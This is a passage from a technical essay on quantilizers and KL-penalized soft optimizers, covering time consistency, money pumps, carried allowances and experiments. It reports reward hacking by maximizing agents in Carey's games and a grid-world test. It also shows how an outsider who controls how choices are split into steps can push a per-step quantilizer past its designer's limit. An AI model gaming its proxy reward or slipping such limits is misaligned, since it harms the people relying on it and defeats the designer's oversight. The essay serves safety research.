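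Before it chooses an agency, the software keeps the best four of the six fares, which save 20, 10, −12 and −14 euros. The average saving is 1 euro, so going to an agency looks better than buying the standard fare. Once it has chosen an agency, it keeps the best two of that agency's three fares, and the average saving is −1 euro at either agency. The software therefore ranks the agencies above the standard fare today but is certain to rank them below it tomorrow.

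The original plan picks the first agency with probability 3/4 and then imitates the clerk there. It picks the second with probability 1/4 and then always takes the fare that saves 20 euros. Software that chooses the agency by this plan and then applies a fresh cutoff of 2/3 loses 1 euro on average instead of saving 1. Its largest density ratio also rises, from 1.5 to 2.25. Replanning at least raised the score in the two-game example, but here it worsens both the score and the guarantee.

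*An Algorithm for Sequential Tail Value at Risk* (Roorda, 2009) gives an even smaller example, with four trajectories. With the signs changed, the prospect is worth 1/8 today but will be worth 0 tomorrow, whatever happens.

Choosing tomorrow's values differently cannot restore consistency in the booking example. *Membership Conditions for Consistent Families of Risk Measures* (Roorda and Schumacher, 2012) proves that today's values leave only one candidate for tomorrow's, even under a weak notion of consistency. For the top-$q$ average, that candidate is the best value from tomorrow on that any distribution over trajectories can achieve while respecting the cap. In the example, this gives 10 euros at the first agency and 20 at the second, the same values a maximizer would assign. Today's value of 1 lies outside that range, so this candidate is inconsistent too.

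These extreme values arise because a cap on whole trajectories allows an agent to do almost anything after a first action, provided that it was unlikely enough to take that action. If software works out what it may do next from the cap alone, it can always maximize, because some permitted plan would hardly ever have led it to this agency. It should therefore be designed to use the probability with which it actually chose the agency.

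Roorda and Schumacher propose capping the density ratio after every possible history as well as on the whole. The software can then no longer treat the 20-euro fare at the second agency as certain, and it values the agencies at −1 euro from the start. In the two games, the extra caps barely lower the average. The best plan that never selects harder than the top eighth in the second game averages 1.6660, compared with 1.6667 for the original.

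This variant is sequentially consistent but not dynamically consistent. Its values never contradict each other outright, but an agent that recalculates will still depart from its plan. For example, if the first number is 1, the plan allows any second number above 0.5, but recalculating again allows only the top eighth.

### Why the exponential is special

In 2009, the mathematicians Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer published a theorem that explains why quantile cutoffs run into this trouble and KL penalties do not. Suppose an agent's value at the outset depends only on the probability distribution of final outcomes. If its values are also dynamically consistent and meet a few basic conditions, they must have the entropic form

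$$V=\frac1\gamma\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma u}\big]$$

for some constant $\gamma$, or be one of its limits. With $\gamma=1/\lambda$ this is the value of an agent with a KL penalty. As $\gamma$ approaches 0 it becomes the plain average, which is what an imitator expects. As $\gamma$ grows without limit it becomes the best outcome that the base could produce, which is what a maximizer expects. The theorem also permits negative $\gamma$, but the value is then below the average, so it cannot belong to an agent that improves on its base.

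A rough argument shows where the exponential comes from. If only the final distribution matters, the agent can treat any lottery as a draw between smaller lotteries. Dynamic consistency lets it replace each smaller lottery with the sure amount it is worth. Together, these properties amount to the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which suggests that the agent averages some increasing function $f(u)$ and then converts the average back into euros. Adding 10 euros to every outcome must also add exactly 10 euros to the lottery's value, which happens only if $f$ is linear or exponential.

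If every saving doubles, a quantilizer's ranking stays the same and its value doubles. The entropic value scales this way only at its two limits, pure imitation and pure maximization. No other consistent value that depends only on the final distribution scales with the stakes, which rules out every quantilizer with a cutoff strictly between 0 and 1. A KL-penalized agent is not ruled out, because its penalty weight is an amount of money, such as 14.4 euros, that does not grow with the stakes.

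The weight also has to stay the same over time. Acciaio and Penner show that the entropic value is consistent when its coefficient is constant, and that a coefficient that only rises or only falls preserves just one side of consistency. In the earlier train-and-plane example, software with a weight of 14.4 euros plans to book the better hotel 89% of the time after choosing the train. If the weight halves before it books, it chooses the better hotel 98% of the time.

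Kupper and Schachermayer's result applies even to short tasks. Their original proof needs an infinite sequence of dates, but Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) prove in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that two periods are enough to leave only the entropic family.

### Values that depend on timing

The assumption that only the final distribution matters is strong. Beiglböck and colleagues compare two payoffs that each pay 1 with the same probability, one settled at the first date and the other at the second. The two payoffs have the same final distribution, so under Kupper and Schachermayer's assumption an agent must value them equally, even if it would care about knowing sooner.

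They replace this assumption with a weaker one, in which the value may depend on the final distribution and on how information about the outcome arrives. Many more values are then consistent. Under a mild continuity condition, the consistent values are exactly those that an agent can build backward from one-step rules. The agent starts with the final outcomes, applies a rule to the last step to get a value for each history before it, applies another rule to those values, and continues to the beginning. The rules can differ from date to date, but each may depend only on the distribution of the next value, given what has happened so far.

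A per-step quantilizer can have a value of this kind. Let $V(h)$ be the value of history $h$, equal to proxy utility when the task is over. Before that, the agent sets

$$V(h)=\text{the top-}q\text{ average of }V(h,a)\text{ when }a\text{ follows }b(a\mid h).$$

The sophisticated agent in the third row of the planner table expects to quantilize at every later step, and it does. When it recalculates tomorrow, it gets the same values it used today, so it keeps to its plan without remembering anything about the past.

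The drawback of its consistency is that the value depends on when the agent chooses as well as on the options. An interface that splits one choice into several yes/no questions therefore makes the agent optimize harder, as it did with the 64 options. Because the theorem permits this dependence, it doesn't force the agent towards an exponential rule.

Strong selection also compounds across steps. Roorda and Schumacher give an example about losses that works equally well for gains. The base has a 1% chance of reaching a favourable situation and, from there, a 1% chance of a further success. One prospect pays 20 if the first event happens, and another pays 100 only if both do. With a cutoff of 0.05 at each step, both prospects have a nested value of 4, although the first is worth twenty times as much on average under the base. With a single cap of 20 on the whole trajectory, the second is worth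 only 0.2.

The nested agent reaches the double success 4% of the time, 400 times as often as the base, while the single cap would allow only 0.2%. Financial mathematicians object to nested measures because caution accumulates until small risks require enormous reserves. In a quantilizer, optimization accumulates by the same arithmetic. Roorda mentions the obvious correction of weakening each step's cutoff to the $T$-th root of the total, but finds that no consistent version stays reasonably close to the original measure when there are many steps, a problem the 100-game example also had.

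An agent can also quantilize each step but be wrong about what it will do later. Suppose booking software has a cutoff of 0.75 for each choice and the clerk picks every option with equal probability. The software will then take the better of two hotels two times in three. If it books the train, the total saving is 30 euros with the better hotel and 0 with the other, so the train has an expected saving of 20 euros.

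If the plane leads to savings of 20 or 12 euros, it is really worth 17.3. Software that calculates values as if it will imitate the clerk at the next stage values the train at 15 and the plane at 16, so it wrongly favours the plane. If the plane instead leads to savings of 23 or 16 euros, it is really worth 20.7. Software that calculates values as if it will maximize at the next stage values the train at 30 and the plane at 23, so it wrongly favours the train. In both cases the software makes a choice today that it would rate as a mistake tomorrow by its own standards, when it calculates what the remaining options are really worth.

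### From random payoffs to an agent's own choices

The theorems are about someone who evaluates a random payoff, whereas a soft optimizer partly decides what happens. They carry over because the base distribution can serve as the random process. The top-$q$ average and the entropic value are both calculated from what the base distribution would do, and the optimizer achieves each value by making the best permitted change to the base's probabilities.

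Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem also requires the following:

- A prospect that is better in every case has at least as high a value.
- Adding a sure amount adds that amount to the value, and a prospect of zero is worth zero.
- Any possible gain, however improbable, has some positive value.
- Fresh randomness arrives at every date, with probabilities that can be divided as finely as one likes.

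The top-$q$ average satisfies the conditions on values, so it must fail dynamic consistency. The condition on randomness is less realistic. A clerk choosing among six fares does not meet it, and in a small enough task a quantilizer may be consistent, for example when only one step involves a real choice. The theorem therefore rules out a general recipe but does not prove that quantilizing is inconsistent in every task. The agency example shows that it can be inconsistent with only six options.

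Chance events are a more serious complication. As the standby tickets showed, an agent should take plain averages over chance events and apply its soft optimization rule only to its own actions. The value of a prospect then depends on whether chance or the agent settles each uncertainty. Two prospects with the same final distribution can therefore differ in value, so Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem no longer applies. Beiglböck and colleagues' framework still covers the agent if choices and chance events alternate on fixed dates, because the agent can average on some dates and quantilize on others.

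Inconsistency in an agent's values doesn't determine what the agent will do. Acciaio and Penner note that no time-consistent risk measure in the usual convex class can start from average value at risk. But a resolute quantilizer can still follow its plan to the end, as long as it doesn't treat each moment as the start of a new problem.

### Carrying the allowance

The simplest way to build a resolute quantilizer is to make its remaining allowance part of the state. The allowance $r$ starts at $q$. Each time the agent acts, it multiplies $r$ by the density ratio of the action it took. If $J(h,r)$ is the best expected proxy utility from history $h$ with allowance $r$, the agent can work backward with

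$$J(h,r)=\max_z\sum_a b(a\mid h)\,z(a)\,J\big((h,a),\,r\,z(a)\big),$$

$$\text{where}\quad\sum_a b(a\mid h)\,z(a)=1\quad\text{and}\quad 0\le z(a)\le\frac1r.$$

Here $z(a)$ is the density ratio the agent gives to action $a$. The upper limit keeps the allowance from exceeding 1, the value at which the agent has to imitate the base for the rest of the task.

At the travel agencies, the allowance starts at 2/3. The plan gives the first agency a density ratio of 1.5, which raises the allowance to 1, so the software imitates the clerk there. The plan gives the second a ratio of 0.5, which lowers the allowance to 1/3, so the software takes only the best of the three fares. The value is $\tfrac34\times(-5.33)+\tfrac14\times20=1$ euro, as planned. If the software repeats the calculation at the agency, it gets the same answer, because the updated allowance contains all the relevant information about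 its earlier choice.

The rule also covers chance events, where the agent takes a plain average of $J$ over the possible results and leaves $r$ unchanged. In the standby example, the agent compares an ordinary ticket worth 60 euros with a standby ticket worth 50, and with a cutoff of 0.25 it always buys the ordinary one. When the first number in the two games is drawn at random, the agent names a second number from the top eighth. The density ratio of every trajectory never exceeds $1/q$, so Taylor's bound still holds for any non-negative hidden cost of a whole trajectory.

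A philosophical objection to this repair is that the software's choice at the second agency depends on what the first one offered, even though it can no longer choose the first. Someone who thinks that only the future should matter to a rational choice will find this odd. Suppose all three fares at the first agency had cost 30 euros more than the standard fare. The software would then have gone to the second agency with probability 3/4, and its allowance there would have been 1. It would have imitated the clerk in choosing among the same three fares from which it otherwise picks only the best.

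The designer has a good reason to accept it, because the safety guarantee covers the distribution of whole trajectories as seen from the start, including those that did not happen. If the agent rarely takes some first action, it can select hard afterwards without making any complete trajectory too likely. Judging each branch by itself would ignore how rarely the agent reaches it. The designer's trust in the base also concerns complete behaviour, so it seems right for the limit to cover the same thing. This case is weaker when the designer wants protection after each particular history, where Roorda and Schumacher's additional caps are more suitable.

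Researchers who optimize average value at risk in Markov decision processes use a related repair. It rests on another formula for the top-$q$ average:

$$A_q(u)=\min_s\left\{s+\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_b\big[\max(u-s,0)\big]\right\}.$$

The best $s$ is the threshold that separates the top fraction from the rest. In the two games, the best $s$ is 1.5, and the formula gives $1.5+8\times0.0208=1.667$. For a fixed $s$, the rest of the formula is an ordinary expectation, which an agent can handle step by step if it tracks how much of the target is left.

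Uğurlu (2018), in *Controlled Markov Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs*, uses this method for a controller meant to keep the average of its worst total costs low. The state becomes a pair, the original state and the target minus the costs so far, and the controller needs no other information about the past. Uğurlu extends the method from finite to infinite tasks, but for infinite tasks fixes the target in advance from a reference policy instead of searching for the best target.

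The analogy with a quantilizer is limited because Uğurlu's controller chooses only its actions, and chance determines which outcomes fall in the tail, while a quantilizer selects a tail of its own possible behaviour. The difference is clearest once the target is used up, when Uğurlu's controller simply minimizes expected cost. A quantilizer with non-negative rewards that has already reached its threshold goes back to imitating the base, because every continuation keeps its total at or above the threshold.

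The methods differ in what the agent has to carry and how much it has to compute.

| Method | Carried besides the state | Computation | Does the plan survive recalculation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff at each step, with nested values | nothing | one backward pass | yes |
| Cap after every history | nothing, if the agent recalculates | a linear program | no |
| Running target | target minus rewards so far | a backward pass over states and targets, then a search for the first target | yes |
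| Remaining allowance | fraction of the base still to be kept | a backward pass over states and allowances | yes |

Roorda found a faster method for the case where the cap applies after every history and payoffs depend only on the endpoint of a simple branching tree. With $T$ steps, it repeats a backward pass at most $(T+1)(T+2)/2$ times, so at most 15 times for four steps.

The target is easier to update than the allowance, because the agent only subtracts its latest reward. But the agent updates a plain target the same way whether the reward came from choice or luck, so a quantilizer that follows one can gamble on standby tickets. An agent that uses the allowance avoids this and doesn't need to store its rewards, but it has to know the probabilities with which it and the base chose each action. Small errors in these probabilities multiply. If an agent underestimates its density ratio by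 a factor of 1.01 at each of 100 steps, the true ratio for the whole trajectory can be 2.7 times the limit.

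## Whether a sequence of offers can exploit a soft optimizer

An agent that recalculates with a fresh cutoff can value something today and be certain to value it less tomorrow, as the booking software did with its two travel agencies. A trader who can predict this can sell it to the agent today and buy it back for less tomorrow. Philosophers call this a money pump.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) begins with a dean who has three contracts to offer in 1955: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. A candidate holds the first contract but prefers the third, because it pays much more. The candidate also prefers the second to the third, and the first to the second, because in each case the higher rank brings more prestige for slightly less pay. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the candidate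 has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

Unlike the candidate, a quantilizer does not have cyclic preferences at any one moment, because it ranks prospects by a number. The trader therefore has to exploit a change in that number over time.

### An asset that loses its value whatever happens

Suppose a trader issues an asset whose payoff depends on a fair coin toss tomorrow. If the coin lands heads, the asset pays 4 euros with probability 0.1 and otherwise costs its owner 1 euro. If it lands tails, the asset pays nothing. The agent has a cutoff of 1/2, so it values the asset at the average of the top half of its possible outcomes.

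| When the agent values the asset | Possible outcomes | Top half | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 (5%), 0 (50%), −1 (45%) | 4 (10%), 0 (90%) | 0.4 |
| Tomorrow, first branch | 4 (10%), −1 (90%) | 4 (20%), −1 (80%) | 0 |
| Tomorrow, second branch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent buys the asset for 0.3 euros today. After the coin toss, the trader offers to buy it back for 0.01 euros, and the agent accepts however the coin lands. The agent is therefore certain to lose 0.29 euros, and the trader never has to pay out on the asset.

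Green (1987), in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, shows which preferences a sequence of offers can exploit. His trader knows the agent's preferences, can have a risk resolved in stages, and can offer swaps between the stages. Such a trader can lead an agent who starts with a sure amount of money to a plainly worse result if and only if the agent values some mixture of two lotteries above both of them.

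The top-$q$ average often values mixtures this way because it is the minimum, over all thresholds $s$, of an ordinary expectation. The best threshold is −1 for the first branch alone and 0 for the second. The mixture's value is calculated with a single threshold for both branches, so it can't be lower than the average of their separate values. If two prospects have the same value but no best threshold in common, a mixture of them has a higher value than either one, and the gain disappears when the agent learns which one it has.

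This agent makes the same mistake as the software that always bought standby tickets, since it treats chance outcomes as if it could choose them. The asset loses 0.25 euros on average, so a quantilizer that takes plain averages over chance events would never buy it.

### The premises of the argument

This trader seems unable to exploit an agent with foresight, because an agent that expects to sell the asset for 0.01 tomorrow won't pay 0.3 for it today. But Gustafsson describes another sequence of offers that works on agents with foresight. Suppose the agent already owns the asset and knows that, if the first branch comes up, the trader will offer 0.05 euros for it. The agent will accept, because the asset will then be worth 0. So today it expects an even chance of 0.05 or nothing, and the top half of those outcomes averages 0.05.

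The trader now offers to go away in return for 0.3 euros. If the agent pays, it keeps an asset worth 0.4, for a net value of 0.1. That is better than 0.05, so it pays. It could have kept the same asset for free by refusing both offers.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, prove that a trader can do something similar whenever the agent foresees a preference reversal. The paper is mainly about people who care whether the odds of a bet are known, but this part of the proof is general. The offers end as soon as the agent pays, so the argument doesn't depend on what the agent would do after an irrational choice. A common objection to earlier money pumps was that they did depend on this.

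The full argument from inconsistency to irrationality needs several premises:

1. The agent's ranking of two prospects will reverse, whatever happens in between.
2. The agent makes a trade whenever it ranks the result higher, and will pay at least a small amount for any improvement.
3. Only what can still happen affects its choice. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
4. The agent knows the whole sequence of offers in advance, so the trader has no advantage in information.
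5. Such a sequence of offers is possible.
6. It is irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free, and preferences that would force an agent to do so in some possible situation are irrational in every situation.

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, reaches a similar conclusion without a trader. He considers rules that cover every finite decision tree (a diagram of choices and chance events). He assumes that an agent treats what remains of a tree as it would treat a separate problem. He also assumes that if two trees offer the same possible consequences, the agent's choices lead to the same consequences in both, whatever the trees' shapes. Together these assumptions imply the independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two lotteries still hold when the same chance of a third is mixed into both. The top-half average violates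 this axiom because the agent prefers 0.05 euros to the asset in the first branch, but today prefers an even chance of that branch's asset to an even chance of 0.05 euros.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the argument in terms of regret over foreseeable mistakes rather than bad luck. He borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, which seems small next to the price of the car. He then realizes that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

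The premises about trading and separability are claims about rationality when applied to people, but for software they are also design decisions, and quantilizers can be built to violate either.

### When the agent makes the choices

A trader who wants to exploit a quantilizer that averages over luck has to use the agent's own choices. Suppose the trader sells a voucher that its owner must use at one of two travel agencies. The first has one fare that is 4 euros below the standard price and nine that are 1 euro above it. The second has ten fares, all at the standard price. The clerk, who is again the base, picks an agency uniformly at random and then picks one of its fares the same way.

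The numbers are the same as for the asset, but now the agent controls every step. With a cutoff of 1/2, its best plan is to go to the first agency with probability 0.1 and always take the cheap fare there, and otherwise to go to the second agency. The plan saves 0.4 euros on average, and this time the agent can achieve that saving.

If the agent applies the cutoff afresh, it pays 0.3 euros for the voucher, chooses an agency according to the plan and then recalculates. At the first agency, the top half of the fares consists of one that saves 4 euros and four that cost 1 euro extra, so the average saving is 0. The agent therefore sells the voucher back for 0.01 euros at either agency and again loses 0.29 euros for certain. Selling is sensible at the second agency, but at the first the agent gives up a 4-euro saving that it could have picked.

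The pump fails if a coin chooses the agency and the software chooses only the fare. A quantilizer that averages over luck then values the voucher at 0 both today and tomorrow. Chance events leave its cutoff unchanged, so they can't cause a reversal by themselves. The trader can exploit this kind of quantilizer only if it has made a choice of its own since it last calculated.

### Three agents that escape

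The next table compares four agents that own the voucher. The last column applies if the trader sells the voucher at today's value and buys it back at the value the agent gives it at the agency. The KL-penalized agent has a penalty weight of 2 euros.

| Agent | Value today | At the first agency | At the second agency | Trader's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh cutoff at each step | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
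| KL penalty | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Fixed cutoff at each step, with foresight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carried allowance | 0.40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The KL-penalized agent goes to the first agency 56% of the time, and the trader then has to pay 0.50 euros to get the voucher back. Buying it back therefore costs the trader 0.28 euros on average, about 0.02 more than the original price. This difference is the penalty the agent assigned to its first choice.

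This agent ranks lotteries by the average of $e^{u/\lambda}$, so it satisfies the independence axiom as long as $\lambda$ stays fixed. Green proves that no trader can money-pump an agent whose preferences satisfy the axiom, even if the agent starts with a risky position instead of cash. *Money pumping*, an online post, explains that if such an agent accepts a swap before a random draw, at least one result must leave it with something it prefers to what it would otherwise have had. The trader therefore cannot be certain of profiting by leading it back to where it started.

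The per-step quantilizer with foresight predicts that it will use a cutoff of 1/2 again at the agency. It expects to save nothing at either one, so it won't pay for the voucher. Its value today averages the best of tomorrow's values, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

The third agent carries its allowance forward. Its plan makes the first agency one fifth as likely as under the clerk, so its allowance there is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac15=\tfrac1{10}$, just enough to select the one cheap fare. The agent values the voucher at 4 euros there and refuses a lower offer. If the trader sells the voucher for 0.3 euros, the trader loses money on average because the agent refuses the lower offer at the first agency.

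These three agents are safe from this trader because none of them values the voucher above the average saving the voucher will bring it. The agent with fresh cutoffs values the voucher according to a plan it will not carry out.

### Accepting offers at random

So far we have assumed that the agent always accepts a trade it prefers. But a quantilizer can also treat accepting and refusing as two actions and choose between them at random. It then accepts at most $1/q$ times as often as an agent that samples from the base distribution.

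The trader can't avoid this limit by making offers that leave the agent indifferent. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines quantilizers in closed form, with options tied at the threshold sharing the available probability in proportion to their base probabilities. An agent that is indifferent between accepting and refusing therefore accepts with the same probability as under the base distribution.

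Suppose the clerk accepts any offer from a strange trader one time in 100, and the pump needs two acceptances. The pump then works on the clerk once in 10,000 attempts. It works at most four times in 10,000 on software that applies a fresh cutoff of 1/2 to each offer, and at most twice in 10,000 on software with a carried allowance. If the clerk instead accepts half of all offers, the pump works on the clerk a quarter of the time. It can work every time on the software with fresh cutoffs, but at most half the time on the software with an allowance.

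With a carried allowance, the agent's average loss to a trader over a whole sequence of offers is at most $1/q$ times the clerk's, counting a net gain as zero loss. This holds even if the agent predicts the trader's behaviour badly, because the allowance depends only on how likely the agent and the base were to make each choice. With fresh cutoffs, a trader whose profit depends on ten acceptances in a row could earn up to 1,024 times as much from the agent as from the clerk.

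When proxy utility is money, an agent with a carried allowance does even better. If it predicts the trader correctly, its plan earns at least as much on average as the base would, so the trader can't take more from it on average than from the clerk. The factor of $1/q$ then matters mainly for losses the score leaves out, such as passengers' personal data. Neither bound helps much if the clerk is easy to fool.

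### Replies from Machina and McClennen

Economists had an earlier reason to look for a way around these arguments, because people in experiments often violate the independence axiom and some theorists wanted to treat such preferences as reasonable. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the premise that only the future matters. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, explain Machina's view that a risk the agent has borne but that did not come about is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" and can still affect what the agent prefers.

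Machina's best-known example is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than choose either child herself, so, like the agent with the asset, she values the mixture above either outcome. After the toss, the losing child might point out that the mother still prefers a coin toss to giving the treat away directly. The mother can reply that the child has already had a fair chance.

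According to *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility*, Machina derives later preferences from the original ones by conditioning on risks already borne, so earlier and later choices always agree. Karni and Safra instead use the same preference function at both dates and ask when the agent will carry out its plan. For a quantilizer, Machina's approach corresponds to carrying an allowance, and Karni and Safra's approach corresponds to applying the original cutoff again.

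McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, replies with resolute planning instead. In the voucher example, the two replies lead to the same behaviour but suggest different software. Software based on Machina's reply values the voucher at 4 euros when it reaches the first agency, so it has no reason to sell. Software based on McClennen's might store the instruction "take the cheap fare" but still value new offers with a cutoff of 1/2. The difference matters when the trader makes an offer that the plan did not cover, because the second kind of software may then fall back on its fresh valuation and sell for 0.01 euros. Software with an allowance can value the new offer correctly.

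Gustafsson considers six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. If an agent's preferences already cover everything it cares about, acting against them is irrational. If it escapes the pump by changing its preferences, that suggests the original ones were at fault. And if it can bind itself to a plan, the decision tree should include binding as an option, and a trader could charge for it. Software that recalculates with fresh cutoffs would pay up to 0.4 euros for a device that carries out its voucher plan. Gustafsson also argues that caring about an old plan for its own sake is like caring about a sunk cost.

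These objections are good ones against a person who is proud of sticking to plans, but they are weaker against a quantilizer, whose allowance tracks a limit its designer set on whole trajectories. The quantilizer also needs no binding device, because its designer built in the allowance before the first offer.

As a compromise, Gul and Lantto propose that if an agent's intended result is still available, and its remaining options are all ones it had at the start, then choosing that result must still be acceptable. They prove that, for preferences that are continuous and always favour better lotteries, this condition is equivalent to betweenness, which means that an agent that is indifferent between two lotteries must also be indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Betweenness is also equivalent to being able to work out the best choice at each final decision separately.

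Quantilizers fail this test too. Each branch of the asset is worth 0 but their mixture is worth 0.4, so the best choice at one agency depends on what the other offers. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which ranks policies by a quantile of their outcomes, similarly warns that ignoring the past when choosing may lead to dominated results if preferences are dynamically inconsistent.

### Who divides the choices

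The per-step quantilizer with foresight needs no allowance, and the voucher pump does not work on it. But its values depend on how its choices are divided into steps, so someone who controls the booking form can influence it without offering any trades.

Suppose the trader promises to show all twenty of the voucher's fares in one list. The software would then sample from the best ten and save 0.4 euros on average, so it pays 0.3 euros for the voucher. The trader then changes the form so that the software must choose an agency first. With a cutoff of 1/2 at each step, the software now expects to save nothing at either agency, so it sells the voucher back for 0.01 euros, losing as much as the agent without foresight.

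This isn't a money pump in Gustafsson's sense, because the software did not know the whole sequence in advance. A rational agent can still be exploited by someone who knows more. A designer would still want to prevent this, and foresight is not enough to do so if outsiders can change the form.

Changing how the choice is divided into steps can do more serious damage, even without deception. Suppose a website lists 64 hotels that save 1, 2, and so on up to 64 euros, and the clerk picks each with equal probability. The website's owner has planted the cheapest hotel, which costs the office 64 euros in ways the score leaves out. If the form instead asks six yes/no questions, a per-step quantilizer with a cutoff of 1/2 again always picks the top option, which is the planted hotel.

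| Form | Average saving | Chance of the planted hotel | Average hidden cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 48.5 | 1 in 32 | 2 | 46.5 |
| Six questions | 64 | certain | 64 | 0 |

The software would even pay for the more dangerous form, because it scores six questions 15.5 euros higher than one list. If the website charges 15 euros for the six questions, the software accepts, and the office ends up 15 euros worse off than if it had booked nothing.

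This may not be exploitation. The software's proxy utility rises from 48.5 to 49 euros even after the fee, so the deal is a good one by that measure. The planted hotel was on the original list, but the software's rule let it pick that hotel at most once in 32 times, so in that sense it did not pay for something it could already have had for free.

But the designer gave the software a cutoff because the score might be wrong, so a higher score can't show that nobody has been exploited. The website has raised the largest density ratio from 2 to 64 and profited from the hidden cost that the limit was meant to contain. The designer loses, and a money-pump test based only on the agent's own values will miss that loss. A better test for a quantilizer is whether an outsider can push its density ratios past the limit its designer chose.

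A per-step quantilizer fails this test, while one that carries a single allowance through all six questions passes. *Embedded Agency* describes the acceptable risk as a setting that the quantilizer's designer chooses. With a per-step cutoff, the person who designs the form can also change that risk.

The effect of dividing a choice into steps can be hard to predict. Splitting the hotel choice made the software optimize harder, but splitting the voucher choice lowered the value it expected from 0.4 to 0. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2012) studies the same comparison in finance and finds that applying a risk measure again at every step can give either a higher or a lower figure than applying it once to the total. For a broad class of measures, computing how far apart the two figures can be is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large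 problem. The computation is easier for average value at risk, the counterpart of the top-$q$ average, which has exact formulas for two periods and fast methods for some longer problems. A designer who uses per-step cutoffs should therefore fix how choices are divided before deployment, and keep both the agent and the people it deals with from changing it.

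## What experiments with learning systems show

The agents discussed so far knew their base distribution exactly and followed their rules without error. A learning system has only examples of the base's behaviour, and it learns an approximation of the intended rule. An experiment therefore tests a limit together with one practical way of applying it.

### Copying the best episodes

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* includes an early test on a small grid where one tile shows a falsely high reward. The quantilizing agent chooses among states, picking at random from those with a high observed reward. Q-learning, a standard method for maximizing reward, spent almost all its time on the false tile. In one setup, its observed reward averaged 0.923 and its true reward 0.009. The quantilizing agent observed about as much reward but earned far more true reward, though with much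 more variance. It did even better when the grid had more than one genuine goal, probably because a random pick was less likely to land on the false tile.

In 2019, Carey moved to harder games and used recordings of human players as the base. Carey ranked whole episodes by total proxy reward, kept the top fraction $q$ and trained a neural network to copy the players' actions in those episodes. Carey tested cutoffs of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01 and compared the results with plain imitation and with an agent trained to maximize the proxy.

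| Game | Proxy reward | True reward | Proxy reward as q falls | True reward compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | how far right the car is | minus 1 for every time step | rises | somewhat lower |
| Hopper | how far the robot leans forward | time plus distance covered | rises | much higher at 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | game score | score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | no clear trend | somewhat lower |

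The maximizers got high proxy rewards and low true rewards in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely.

Carey's abstract describes quantilization as outperforming the baselines. It did outperform the maximizers, but imitation did better than quantilization in two of the three games. Quantilization worked best in Hopper, although the theory favoured Video Pinball, the only game that meets the condition for a guarantee, since its hidden effects are never positive. In Hopper, human players who leaned further forward tended to do better, so the proxy was a useful guide within the range of human play.

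Lack of data may explain some of the poor results. A cutoff of 0.01 leaves only about nine of the 901 human episodes for Mountain Car, 38 of the 3,835 for Hopper and four of the 380 for Video Pinball.

Copying whole episodes this way also changes the guarantee. A network that chooses each action from the current state has no record of the rewards it has earned, so it cannot carry an allowance. If a network were trained on the top eighth of pairs in Taylor's two number-naming games but could not see the first number when naming the second, it would still average 1.667. Its largest density ratio would be 16 instead of 8, because each number can be four times as likely as under the base. Over 100 games with a cutoff of 0.01, the largest ratio would exceed $10^{17}$ instead of staying at 100.

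In a game without chance, a perfect copy still visits each state as often as the selected episodes do. It therefore keeps the guarantee for harm that adds up over states but loses it for harm caused by combinations of actions. Carey's experiments did not distinguish these two kinds of harm, because the true rewards were sums over time steps or nearly so.

### Quantilization against a KL penalty

The most direct comparison between quantilization and a KL penalty comes from the 2025 edition of the AI Safety Camp, an online research programme. Kolb and four colleagues developed practical variants of quantilization and compared them with ordinary KL-regularized training on two tasks, one with many steps and one with a language model. Quantilization did better on both.

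In the language-model task, each complete answer counted as a single action, so nothing could compound between decisions. For the task with many steps, Kolb had planned to apply a smooth threshold to whole trajectories. *Scalable Soft Optimization* explains that this is nearly the same as KL-regularized training with a cap on the total reward. A trajectory with total reward $R$ gets the weight

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R-\beta)}},$$

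where $\beta$ is the threshold. With a threshold of 10, raising the total from 8 to 12 makes a trajectory 7.4 times as likely relative to the base. Raising it from 12 to 20 adds only another 14%, whereas exponential weights would make the trajectory almost 3,000 times as likely.

This is a good reason to expect quantilization to do better when very high scores come from errors in the proxy. Kolb planned to modify environments to offer opportunities for severe over-optimization, which would favour a capped reward. The team also struggled to find tasks with a suitable base policy and settled on one of each kind.

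The AI Safety Camp lists a short talk as the project's only output, and its summary includes no scores. The result is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how large the advantage was or whether a different penalty weight would have removed it.

### Best of n answers, or best of n blocks

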